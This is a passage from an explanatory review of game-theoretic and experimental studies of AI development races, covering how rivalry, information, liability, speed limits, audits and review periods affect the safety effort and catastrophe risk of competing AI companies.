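The case where no team has any information is the simplest illustration of why extra teams add danger. If one of *n* equal teams reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, however many rivals it has. The reduction also raises the risk of disaster, but only if that team wins, which happens one time in *n*. More rivals therefore shrink the added risk a team creates by cutting safety, while its gain in the chance of winning stays the same. The resulting safety level is *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

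Information also usually adds danger, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions, whereas a strong team that knows only its own strength can stay careful. But information sometimes reduces danger. With two teams, *μ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capabilities and 67% if they know everyone's. Extra teams can also reduce danger when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

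In this model, the only downside of safety is a lower chance of winning, so a team without rivals always chooses complete safety. The model's assumptions therefore make rivalry the source of all the risk. A real developer with no rivals would still have to pay its testers, so it might well do too little testing.

### Why more companies means more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. The companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so putting more into safety leaves less for speed. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

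A simpler example than theirs shows why. In it, a company's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's spending on speed, and the chance that its AI is safe equals the share of its own budget that it spends on safety. It earns 1 if it wins safely and nothing otherwise. With *n* equal companies, each does best by spending (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1) of its budget on speed. That is one third with two companies and four ninths with five, so the risk of disaster rises from 33% to 44%. The risk rises because a company that spends 1% more on speed improves its chance of winning by about 0.5% against one equal rival and 0.8% against four.

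Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that when the number of companies passes a critical level, the expected value to them of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

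Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it first, but AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −20 to every company. A company with no rivals would expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 from building it, so it would not build it. If a rival is going to build AGI anyway, the company expects −0.4 × 20 = −8 from staying out. Joining the race with an even chance of winning gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 8 = −5, so it joins.

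This could explain why some heads of AI companies are building technology that they warn could cause a catastrophe. A belief that their own company would be more careful than the others could also explain it. In the example, though, neither company wants to be the only one racing, because it would get −2 instead of 0. An agreement to stay out would hold if each trusted the other to keep it, as in the stag hunt.

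The critical number also determines whether limits on computing power make AGI safer. Giving each company fewer resources always delays AGI. If the number of companies is above the critical number, it also makes AGI less dangerous. Below that number, it makes AGI more dangerous, because companies have less to devote to safety as well as to speed. For instance, a developer that was putting 60 units into speed and 40 into safety might respond to a cap of 70 units by putting 45 into speed and 25 into safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

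That advice would suit the largest developers well. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may support industry-wide rules because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. But a company that only wanted to keep newcomers out would support many of the same rules, so a company's support is weak evidence that it feels that pressure.

Voluntary restraint works better in this model than in a strict prisoner's dilemma. According to UChicago Harris, if one company commits to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. A cautious public AGI project could have the same effect on private developers. Both results depend on rivals believing the commitment.

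### When danger ends the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse catastrophe does not deter companies from deploying when both competitors would suffer it, because the loss cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. A larger loss instead expands what Tan calls the "suicide region", where they deploy at a negative expected value. In the example above, raising the loss from 20 to 100 changes the value of staying out to −40 and of joining to −37, so joining is still better by 3.

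The cancellation depends on a company having no influence over whether the catastrophe happens. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that have some influence. They develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. Disaster would end both companies' profits, but the danger disappears once both have stopped, and they continue to profit from the technology they already have. Each weighs the growth in its profits against the danger. If further development would raise its profits at a rate of 50% a year, it continues until the rate of disaster also reaches 50% a year, which means about a 39% chance of disaster within a year.

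If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before that point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will then prefer to stop too.

That can still be very late. In one of the paper's examples, the rate of disaster starts at 0.2 per period and grows as the technology advances. The paper's formulas imply that a company whose rival never advances would stop after about 1.9 periods, when the chance of disaster has reached 44%. Two evenly matched companies can race for about 3.5 periods, which raises the chance to 78%. Rivalry adds much of the risk in this example, but even a company whose rival never advances takes a risk that few outsiders would accept.

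Companies can keep racing forever if they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, because the first to stop loses ground until its rival finds out. The delay needed to sustain an endless race depends on the danger. In another example, where each further period of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster, the delay must average more than 15 periods.

Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the news takes two periods on average and each company suspects that its rival would never stop. With the same numbers, both race until disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, they might stop together or race forever. Above 17%, two willing companies become less likely to race forever, and at 50% the probability that they do is at most about 4%. Fairly modest trust is enough here because the danger is so extreme.

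In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh allow companies to pause and start again. They also add a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and advances at a steady speed, *g*. The companies' top speed is 1, and *g* is below 1. Disaster is possible only while the most advanced technology is ahead of the threshold. A company's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. If the rate of disaster, *λ*, is constant above the threshold, there are three cases for two companies that start level with each other and with the threshold:

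- If *λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they cannot sustain a safe pace and racing is the only stable outcome of the two.
- If *λ* lies between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and keeping to the safe pace are stable.
- If *λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*, the safe pace is stable and unconditional racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves faster, at *g* = 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2 because companies give up less growth by waiting for it. But if the technology is already far ahead of the threshold, waiting takes so long that the leader keeps racing even when the danger is high.

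In the middle case, both companies prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. A temporary rule that slowed both might be enough, since neither would have a reason to speed up after it expired.

Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to maintain. If companies build models internally and release them later, one can race unnoticed and gain a lead before the other reacts. In the middle case, the companies can maintain the safe pace only if the delay before release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside the companies and report on their internal progress.

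This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a safety level once, so they can learn only how close the competition is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to a rival's move, so a company can benefit from being seen to slow down. Real developers revise their plans all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is a better guide to whether a disclosure law would help. But a law could reveal capabilities without revealing restraint. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled races between states and found that they are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

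In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, "high danger" means danger to the companies, whose only loss in a disaster is their own future profits. An accident that killed thousands of people but left the industry profitable would not slow the race in these models.

### Releasing now or testing first

Developers can race even when a catastrophe would not affect them all. In *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two companies that can each release a model now or spend a period testing it first. A company that releases an unsafe model pays damages and withdraws it, while one that releases a safe model before its rival keeps more than half of the market afterwards.

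Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being safe, the whole market is worth 1 per period, and an accident costs a monopolist 3 in damages. Testing reveals for certain whether the model is safe, and the two companies' models are so alike that both are safe or neither is. A monopolist that waits expects to earn 0.7. If it releases immediately, it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 in the first period and 0.7 in the second, a total of 0.5, so it prefers to wait.

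Two companies that both wait expect 0.35 each, half of the monopolist's 0.7. If both release immediately, they expect 0.25 each. What they do depends on how much of the market a company keeps by releasing first:

| First company's later market share | Payoff from releasing while the rival waits | Payoff from waiting while the rival releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 0.22 | 0.28 | Both wait |
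| **70%** | 0.29 | 0.21 | Both wait or both release |
| **90%** | 0.43 | 0.07 | Both release |

At 90%, releasing first gives 0.43 instead of 0.35, so both companies would be tempted to break an agreement to wait. At 70%, neither wants to release first, but each would follow if the other did. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

They also found that races are more likely when companies' technologies are similar, because two similar models are more often both safe, and a head start is most valuable when a safe rival is about to arrive. But if tests are poor, similarity can instead lead each company to hold back and let the other discover the dangers by releasing first. The companies then release less than would maximize their joint profits. As models become more likely to be unsafe, the usual pattern is a race to the bottom, then too few early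 releases, and finally none, with or without competition.

The Toulouse model is directly relevant to whether liability could replace a rule. A company ignores harm to outsiders, but it also ignores the benefits that its customers enjoy beyond what they pay. Damages equal to the full harm would therefore make it too cautious. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist has the right incentives when

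*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*)

where *L* is the damages it pays, *D* is the total harm, and *C* is the customers' benefit for each 1 of profit. With a harm of 12 and a benefit of 3, the right amount is 3, as in the example. Yet at a 90% market share the two competitors still release too early. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be justified.

That conclusion does not yet follow, because higher damages could also stop this race. If an accident cost 5 instead of 3, each company would do better to wait, whatever its rival did. But damages that high can discourage companies from releasing useful models when tests are imperfect, and they deter only companies that could pay them.

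### What the models assume, and what someone could measure

The argument that rivalry lowers safety effort depends mainly on four assumptions, though no single model needs all of them in their strongest form.

1. Arriving first brings a large prize.
2. Safety work slows a developer down.
3. A catastrophe hurts every developer, including those that were careful.
4. Customers cannot see how safe a model is, so a careful developer does not win business for its care.

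A model with these assumptions can prove that rational companies would cut their precautions even though all of them would prefer not to, so such behaviour doesn't require stupidity or malice. It can also identify which facts matter. In the Toulouse model, for example, a first mover's market share determines whether companies wait or race. But the model cannot be used to measure how much safety effort real developers have given up. In the table for Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster ranges from 0% to 67% depending only on the number of teams and what they know. The model also uses a level of enmity between teams, from 0 to 1, which nobody has measured for OpenAI and Google. Even *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which gives figures for a race between three labs, uses illustrative inputs rather than estimates. Experiments can test whether people respond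 to such incentives as the models predict, but not how strong the incentives are in the industry.

The prize is probably the easiest of the four to measure. Researchers could compare how many customers a developer gains by launching a capability first with how many of them it keeps after competitors catch up. Choi and colleagues give reasons to expect a lasting advantage: data from users improves the model, better models speed up work on their successors, and an assistant that has learned a customer's habits is hard to replace. They also cite work suggesting that the benefit of user data may be small where rivals can get the same data or where extra data soon stops helping.

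Developers could measure the trade-off between speed and safety by recording how many days each test adds to a launch and how much computing power it takes from other work. An outsider would need access to those records to do the same. The trade-off may differ between tests. An automated check that runs overnight adds almost no time, while a month-long study of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might delay the launch by a month.

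Nobody can measure how an AI catastrophe would affect the industry before one happens, but smaller accidents provide some evidence. Researchers can check whether one developer's accident reduces its competitors' share prices or sales as well as its own. If the developer's customers move to its competitors instead, the loss isn't shared across the industry, and developers have a stronger private reason to avoid accidents.

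A researcher could test what customers can see by showing business buyers the same model with different published safety results and asking what they would pay. Contracts would be better evidence than surveys, since buyers may claim to care about safety and then choose on price.

### The case that developers already have enough reason to be careful

Critics of the race argument can say that a developer's interests are close enough to everyone else's. Its staff would suffer in a catastrophe too, its shares would be worthless, and its customers want products that work. Choi and colleagues' formula supports a subtler version of this objection. A company that bears only a tenth of the harm it causes still has the right incentives if its customers gain 9 for each 1 of profit, because it then also receives only a tenth of the benefit it creates.

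For extreme risks, the benefits to customers are unlikely to balance the harm to other people. Imagine that a company worth $1 trillion can earn $20 billion from a launch that has a 1% chance of destroying the company and causing $50 trillion of damage to other people. Its owners can lose only the company, so their expected loss is $10 billion, less than the launch would earn, and they go ahead. The expected loss to everyone else is $500 billion. The launch is worthwhile for society only if customers gain at least $490 billion, more than 24 times what the company earns.

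Managers who fear extinction stand to lose more than their shares, and that fear would restrain a company with no rivals. But if they expect a competitor to build the same system anyway, stopping does little to protect them, and they are in the same position as the company that chose −5 over −8.

Customers' demand for reliability is a more serious consideration. Trout argues that the earlier point about invented facts also applies to many types of accident, because investing in safety is hard to separate from improving the product. The race models leave this out because safety in them only slows a company down.

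The same pressure does little to protect victims who are not customers. Trout thinks developers do neglect catastrophic risks, and cites a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories have the selection problem common to press reports, so they are not conclusive.

Comparing how a single developer changes its different tests after a rival launches would be more informative. If the race models are right, the developer would keep the tests for failures its customers would notice and cut the tests for dangers they would never see. If demand for reliability protected outsiders as well as customers, it would shorten all its tests by roughly the same amount, or none of them.

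## What a common speed limit would change: a calibrated model of three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan gives illustrative figures for how much danger rivalry adds and how much a speed limit would remove. He models three equal labs during a "takeoff", the period between the first AI that can automate software engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits every lab's research, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 5.8%.

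### Compute, capability and danger

Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, between serving customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does. Research has diminishing returns, so four times as much compute only doubles the speed of progress at a given level of capability. Better models also speed up research, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start.

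A lab that halves its research share from 50% to 25% therefore finishes only 4.1 months later, in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is small partly because the lab has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

Some of the danger comes from using a model of a given capability, and it grows with each month of use. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet, so it grows with each step in capability. Safety research reduces both, and in the scenario a year of it multiplies the hazard at every later stage by 0.36.

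The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Adding it up over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, which can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. The racing labs accumulate a hazard of 1.386, which converts to a probability as follows:

*P* = 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup> = 1 − e<sup>−1.386</sup> = 1 − 0.25 = 75%

Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also adds months of exposure to risk. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month". At racing speed, the extra knowledge lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.026, for a net reduction of roughly 0.0825. One month's delay by all three labs would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay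 would only add exposure, and the labs would not slow down either when racing or under a common rule.

### Why the labs race

Each lab wants to finish early and win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three. Suppose the prize is worth 3 and a surviving lab is worth 1 without it, the ratio Gan uses. A lab with a one-in-three chance of winning then has an expected value of 2.

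Suppose lab A finishes a month later while B and C keep to their schedules. A's own system produces a third of the danger, so the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by a third of 8.25%, which raises A's expected payoff by about 2.75%. But A's profits also arrive a month later, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.25%. Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which lowers the payoff by another 0.05, or 2.5% of the original 2. The two losses add up to the same 2.75%, so A has no reason to change its speed.

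Under a common rule, all three labs finish a month later. The cumulative hazard falls by the full 8.25%, no lab's chance of winning changes, and the only loss is the 0.25%. The labs gain from further delay until the benefit of another month falls to 0.25%, which happens when research takes 0.06% of their compute, close to a pause. They still reach the end of the takeoff because their total compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months.

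For *N* labs, the race settles where the value of a month, *V*, satisfies

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

where *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, *κ* is how strongly a month's head start affects the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs could earn. Under the common rule, the condition is simply *V* = *r*.

### Separating the contest effect from the hazard externality

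In this example, the contest effect is the chance of winning the prize that A would lose by waiting, and the hazard externality is only the benefit of A's delay to B and C. Gan leaves out harm to the public. His common rule is the speed that would maximise the three labs' joint profits, so a regulator who also counted the public's losses might want a slower speed.

The calibrated model also omits what customers lose while they wait for better AI models, which a regulator would have to count. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier race model in which punishing unsafe developers can reduce innovation through over-regulation.

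Gan removes the two effects separately and together, which gives these chances of catastrophe:

| | Speed helps a lab win the prize | Speed does not affect who wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Each lab counts only its own losses** | 75% | 12% |
| **Each lab counts all three labs' losses** | 33% | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

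The order in which the two effects are removed matters because each makes the other stronger. With neither effect, labs accept another month of delay if it is worth at least 0.25%. The externality alone raises that threshold to 0.75%, the contest alone raises it to 2.75%, and together they raise it to 8.25%. The combined increase is 8 percentage points, 5 more than the sum of the separate increases (0.5 and 2.5). The extra 5 points arise because a lab that ignores two thirds of the benefit of its delay needs three times as large a benefit to make up for a lost chance at the prize. Removing either effect eliminates those 5 points, so they are attributed to whichever effect is removed first. Saying that the contest causes 91% of the avoidable risk would therefore be misleading.

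The 33% case also suggests charging each lab in advance for the danger it creates for the other two, as an alternative to a speed limit. This would slow each lab down without capping its research, and a higher charge could slow it further.

### What the alternatives achieve

The table below shows the model's results for several arrangements. Unless otherwise noted, there are three labs, and each uses 5% of its compute for safety.

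| Arrangement | Share of compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Three labs race** | 50% | 75% |
| **One lab adopts the common-rule share** | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| **Every lab spends 25% on safety, with no speed limit** | 75% | 53.6% |
| **Two labs race instead of three** | 11% | 53% |
| **Common rule with at most 12 months of delay** | 7.7% | 47% |
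| **Common rule with no deadline** | 0.06% | 5.8% |

One lab's restraint achieves only 27% of the risk reduction from the full common rule, because the other two labs produce most of the danger. Gan's formulas imply that the risk would be 61% if those two labs kept to their original speed, so their slowdown lowers it by only about 4 points. The restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more optimistic that competitors would follow a company that slowed down.

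Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three labs would fail, because each could gain by speeding up again. But the labs in his model choose their research shares once and cannot respond if a rival breaks its promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies can respond, they can sometimes keep to a safe pace without a law. Gan's result is therefore weak evidence against voluntary agreements whose members can monitor one another.

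He finds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 would not slow the race. The six companies that joined it promised internal controls and outside audits but no limit on speed, so an audited lab that waited a month would still lose the same chance of winning the prize.

Audits could still lead labs to do more safety work. To estimate the largest plausible benefit, Gan assumes that every lab spends 25% of its compute on safety. The risk falls to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also limits speed. The labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. They also speed up if safety research becomes 25% more productive, so the risk falls from 75% to only 66%, rather than to the 63% expected at an unchanged speed.

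The model probably exaggerates this response. A lab that spends 25% of its compute on safety and 75% on research has none left for customers, which few real companies could afford. Labs in the model can do it because Gan leaves out the revenue they earn during the takeoff. He also leaves out how an audit works, including the possibility that an auditor finds a dangerous AI model and gets the lab to stop using it. An audit that could halt training would partly be a speed limit, so his conclusion applies only to audits that leave each lab free to choose its pace.

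Open publication would slow the race as much as the common rule if every lab published its capability findings immediately. Extra research by A would then advance all three labs equally, so A could not get ahead and the contest would disappear. The research would also increase the danger from all three labs' systems, and A would have to weigh that whole increase against the small benefit of finishing sooner. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign competitors would read whatever they published.

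*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, applies the same logic more narrowly. The proposal, by a group that forecasts AI progress, would require labs to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the results. A lab that secretly used this compute to improve its models' capabilities would have to share its findings with competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat.

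The same proposal helps to show how much of the common rule's benefit is achievable. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US development halted. A US law would therefore be unlikely to extend the takeoff by 51 months unless China slowed down too. If the delay is capped at 12 months, the common rule reduces the risk to 47%, only about 7 points lower than if every lab had to spend 25% on safety. For a legislator in one country, that is a fairer comparison than 75% against 5.8%.

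### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The group described itself as highly uncertain and gave the figures "for the sake of example". It also suggested that government limits on each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, could reduce the 75% to about 40%.

Gan uses the 40% to set how quickly safety research produces knowledge, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would achieve the same reduction. A year of safety research cuts the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds a hazard of about 0.02, and the total of 0.51 converts to a probability of 40%. But the AI Futures Project expected its system to encourage safer model designs, closer monitoring and the withdrawal of misaligned models, as well as delay. If those measures account for part of the improvement,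 a year's delay reduces the risk by less than Gan assumes.

Gan also derives the strength of the contest from an assumption rather than a measurement. He assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their compute on research, then chooses the value of *κ* that makes this their best decision. With that value, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. At a research share of 50%, a month of delay is worth 8.25%. The cost of waiting and the externality account for 0.75 points of this, and he attributes the remaining 7.5 to the contest. If real labs hurry for some other reason, such as overconfidence in their safety work, this method counts that as part of the contest effect.

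The racing risk depends heavily on the strength of the contest. If a head start mattered half as much, the risk would be 49% instead of 75%.

The model's results also depend on what labs believe about the danger. Gan's labs race even though they know that racing carries a 75% risk. If the risk at full speed were below about 11.8%, waiting costs and the externality alone would push labs past a 50% research share, and the model could not fit a contest effect. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5% to 10%, although those estimates did not assume a full-speed takeoff. In this model, managers who believed the full-speed risk was that low would race even without a prize.

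The calibration works at a full-speed risk of 25%, but the contest matters less there. The common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of that reduction if Gan removes it first and 20% if he removes it second, an average of 44%.

The calibration also fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spend 50% on research would do better either by almost stopping or by racing as fast as possible, so 50% is not a stable outcome. This is a serious limitation because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, according to Gan. The calibration fails too if a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from models in use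 rather than from training stronger ones.

The race can persist despite these failures. When Gan keeps the original contest strength but shortens the takeoff to nine months, labs use 95% of their compute for research and the risk is 77%, compared with 9.8% under a common rule. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size, provided that safety research makes good use of the extra time.

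### Waiting periods and frozen models

A regulator might try to slow the race by making companies wait before release. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that this would make models worse. Qi models two companies whose products improve with time, and the first to release gets the larger share of the market. When a company declares its model ready, it must stop developing it and wait for a fixed review period. Qi claims that companies would declare their models ready earlier by exactly the length of the review. They would release on the same date as they would without the review, but with less developed models.

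The paper's equations do not support this. A company declares its model ready once going first is worth as much as going second with a better model. The review delays the income from both options equally, so it reduces the value of both by the same percentage and leaves the choice unchanged. Qi's proof reaches this point but then still subtracts the length of the review.

In Qi's numerical example, companies release their models at time 0.38 if there is no review. According to Qi, a review lasting 0.19 would lead them to declare their models ready at 0.19. But a company that did so would earn about 0.12, compared with 0.21 if it let its rival go first. Both companies would do better to wait until 0.38 and release at 0.57, with models of the same quality as without a review. Qi puts social welfare at −0.59 without a review and −1.14 with one. The corrected figure with a review is about −0.58,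 so the review slightly improves welfare.

If companies can keep improving their models during the review, they would file early and release the same model on the same date as they would without a waiting period, so the waiting period would have no effect. A review could still lower quality if it made going first more valuable. For instance, if officials examined one model at a time, the second company to file would have to wait its turn, so both would have a reason to file sooner.

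Qi's case for a minimum quality standard is stronger. If a company cannot release a model until the model meets the standard, it gains nothing by declaring the model ready too soon. But Qi acknowledges that the standard may become just a delay if nobody can define it precisely.

Waiting can also be useful in itself. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a lab that can give defenders access to a new model before attackers get it. A longer head start provides more protection, but the losses from withholding the model grow with every round.

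### Weak duties on the wrong company

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a minimum safety standard can make a product less safe. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as healthcare. Each decides how much to invest in safety, and they share the revenue from the finished product.

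In the main example, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows the outcomes under different rules, counting only the profits from safety.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
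| **Specialist must reach 0.4** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| **Developer must reach 0.3 and specialist 0.6** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

When only the specialist has to meet a standard of 0.4, the developer can stop investing in safety and rely on the specialist instead. The developer loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. In this example, a standard backfires between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by not investing. A standard above 0.5 can't backfire, because the finished product must be safer than it was without the rule.

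The paper's general theorem contains a slip. As printed, it sets the standard just below the safety of the developer's unfinished model. In the example, that standard would be just under 0.25 and would change nothing. The standard should be just below the safety of the finished product. With that correction, the theorem holds at least when work on a model's performance does not affect the cost of making it safe.

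The last row of the table shows the remedy Laufer and colleagues propose, which is to require both companies to meet suitable standards. The product then becomes safer and both companies earn more. Without the rule, neither would invest that much, because each would rather leave the extra work to the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma between a supplier and its customer, and it can arise even if neither has a competitor.

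Competition might reduce the harm from a weak standard. The specialist's profit falls from 0.19 to 0.04 when the developer stops investing in safety, so the specialist would have good reason to switch to another developer that still invested in it. Laufer and colleagues leave the case of several competing developers to future research.

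## What people do in an experimental AI race

The race models predict how rational companies would respond to competition. To see how people respond, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran a simple race as an experiment, published in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited paid participants through Prolific, a research website, and matched them in pairs. Each participant ran an imaginary company competing with the other's for "technological supremacy".

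In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe move took a company 1 step forward and an Unsafe move took it 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and players didn't know which round would be the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

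After the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it. Losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. With a maximum risk of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win by half a step and could expect about 103. But if both always chose Unsafe, they could expect only 27 each. With a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each, slightly more than two who always chose Safe, so choosing Unsafe in that group was not really careless.

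### The planned tests

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not change their predictions to fit the results. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices. They measured this willingness by offering each participant six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

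The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The rule that protected losers may partly explain this. At 90%, a player who chose Safe once and then always Unsafe would stay half a step behind a reckless rival and collect about 17 units without any risk, while matching that rival from the start would be worth about 7.

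The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results led them to revise their model. Players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and the difference from each of the other groups was barely statistically significant (a figure caption in the paper reverses the direction). But the groups played on different dates and differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that adjust for nationality, sex, age and appetite for risk, the differences between the groups are not significant.

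### Copying a rival and falling behind

The findings in the paper's title and abstract come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised after the planned tests had failed. Such analyses can suggest hypotheses, but they are weaker evidence because some pattern will often turn up by chance. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and estimate how the odds of an Unsafe move varied with what had happened before. A positive coefficient means Unsafe was more likely. The table shows the two fullest versions, only one of which accounts for the player's choice in the first round.

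| | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponent's last move was Unsafe** | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) |
| **Each step further ahead, after both chose Safe** | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) |
| **Change in the effect of position if the player's own last move was Unsafe** | 0.448 (*p* = 0.016) | 0.466 (*p* = 0.011) |

A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by e<sup>0.607</sup>, or about 1.8. A player who had just chosen Safe and would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have a 65% chance given an Unsafe move by the opponent.

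The evidence for copying is weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair to have its own general tendency towards Unsafe moves (coefficient 0.282, *p* = 0.057). This partly corrects for partners who seem to copy each other but are both reckless for some other reason. It may also correct too much, since partners who really do copy each other become alike.

The result about falling behind is weaker still, as it is barely significant in one of the two versions and not significant in the other. It also applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. In that case, being one step behind instead of level would raise a 50% chance of an Unsafe move to about 57%. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the coefficient becomes −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170, so players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe. Simpler regressions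 that average over all situations also have small positive coefficients, though neither is significant at the 5% level.

Even where trailing players did take more risks, they may have done so because they feared losing or because they had already given up on winning. An Unsafe move always paid 1.4 units more than a Safe one in the same round, and a loser could not suffer a setback, so players who expected to lose could choose Unsafe just for the extra payoff.

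Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these regressions do not isolate causes, because each move depends on the whole history of the race. They also built a model of how strategies spread through a population, and it reproduces the general pattern. But they used the regressions to help choose the model's strategies, so the match is not an independent test.

### No group without a rival

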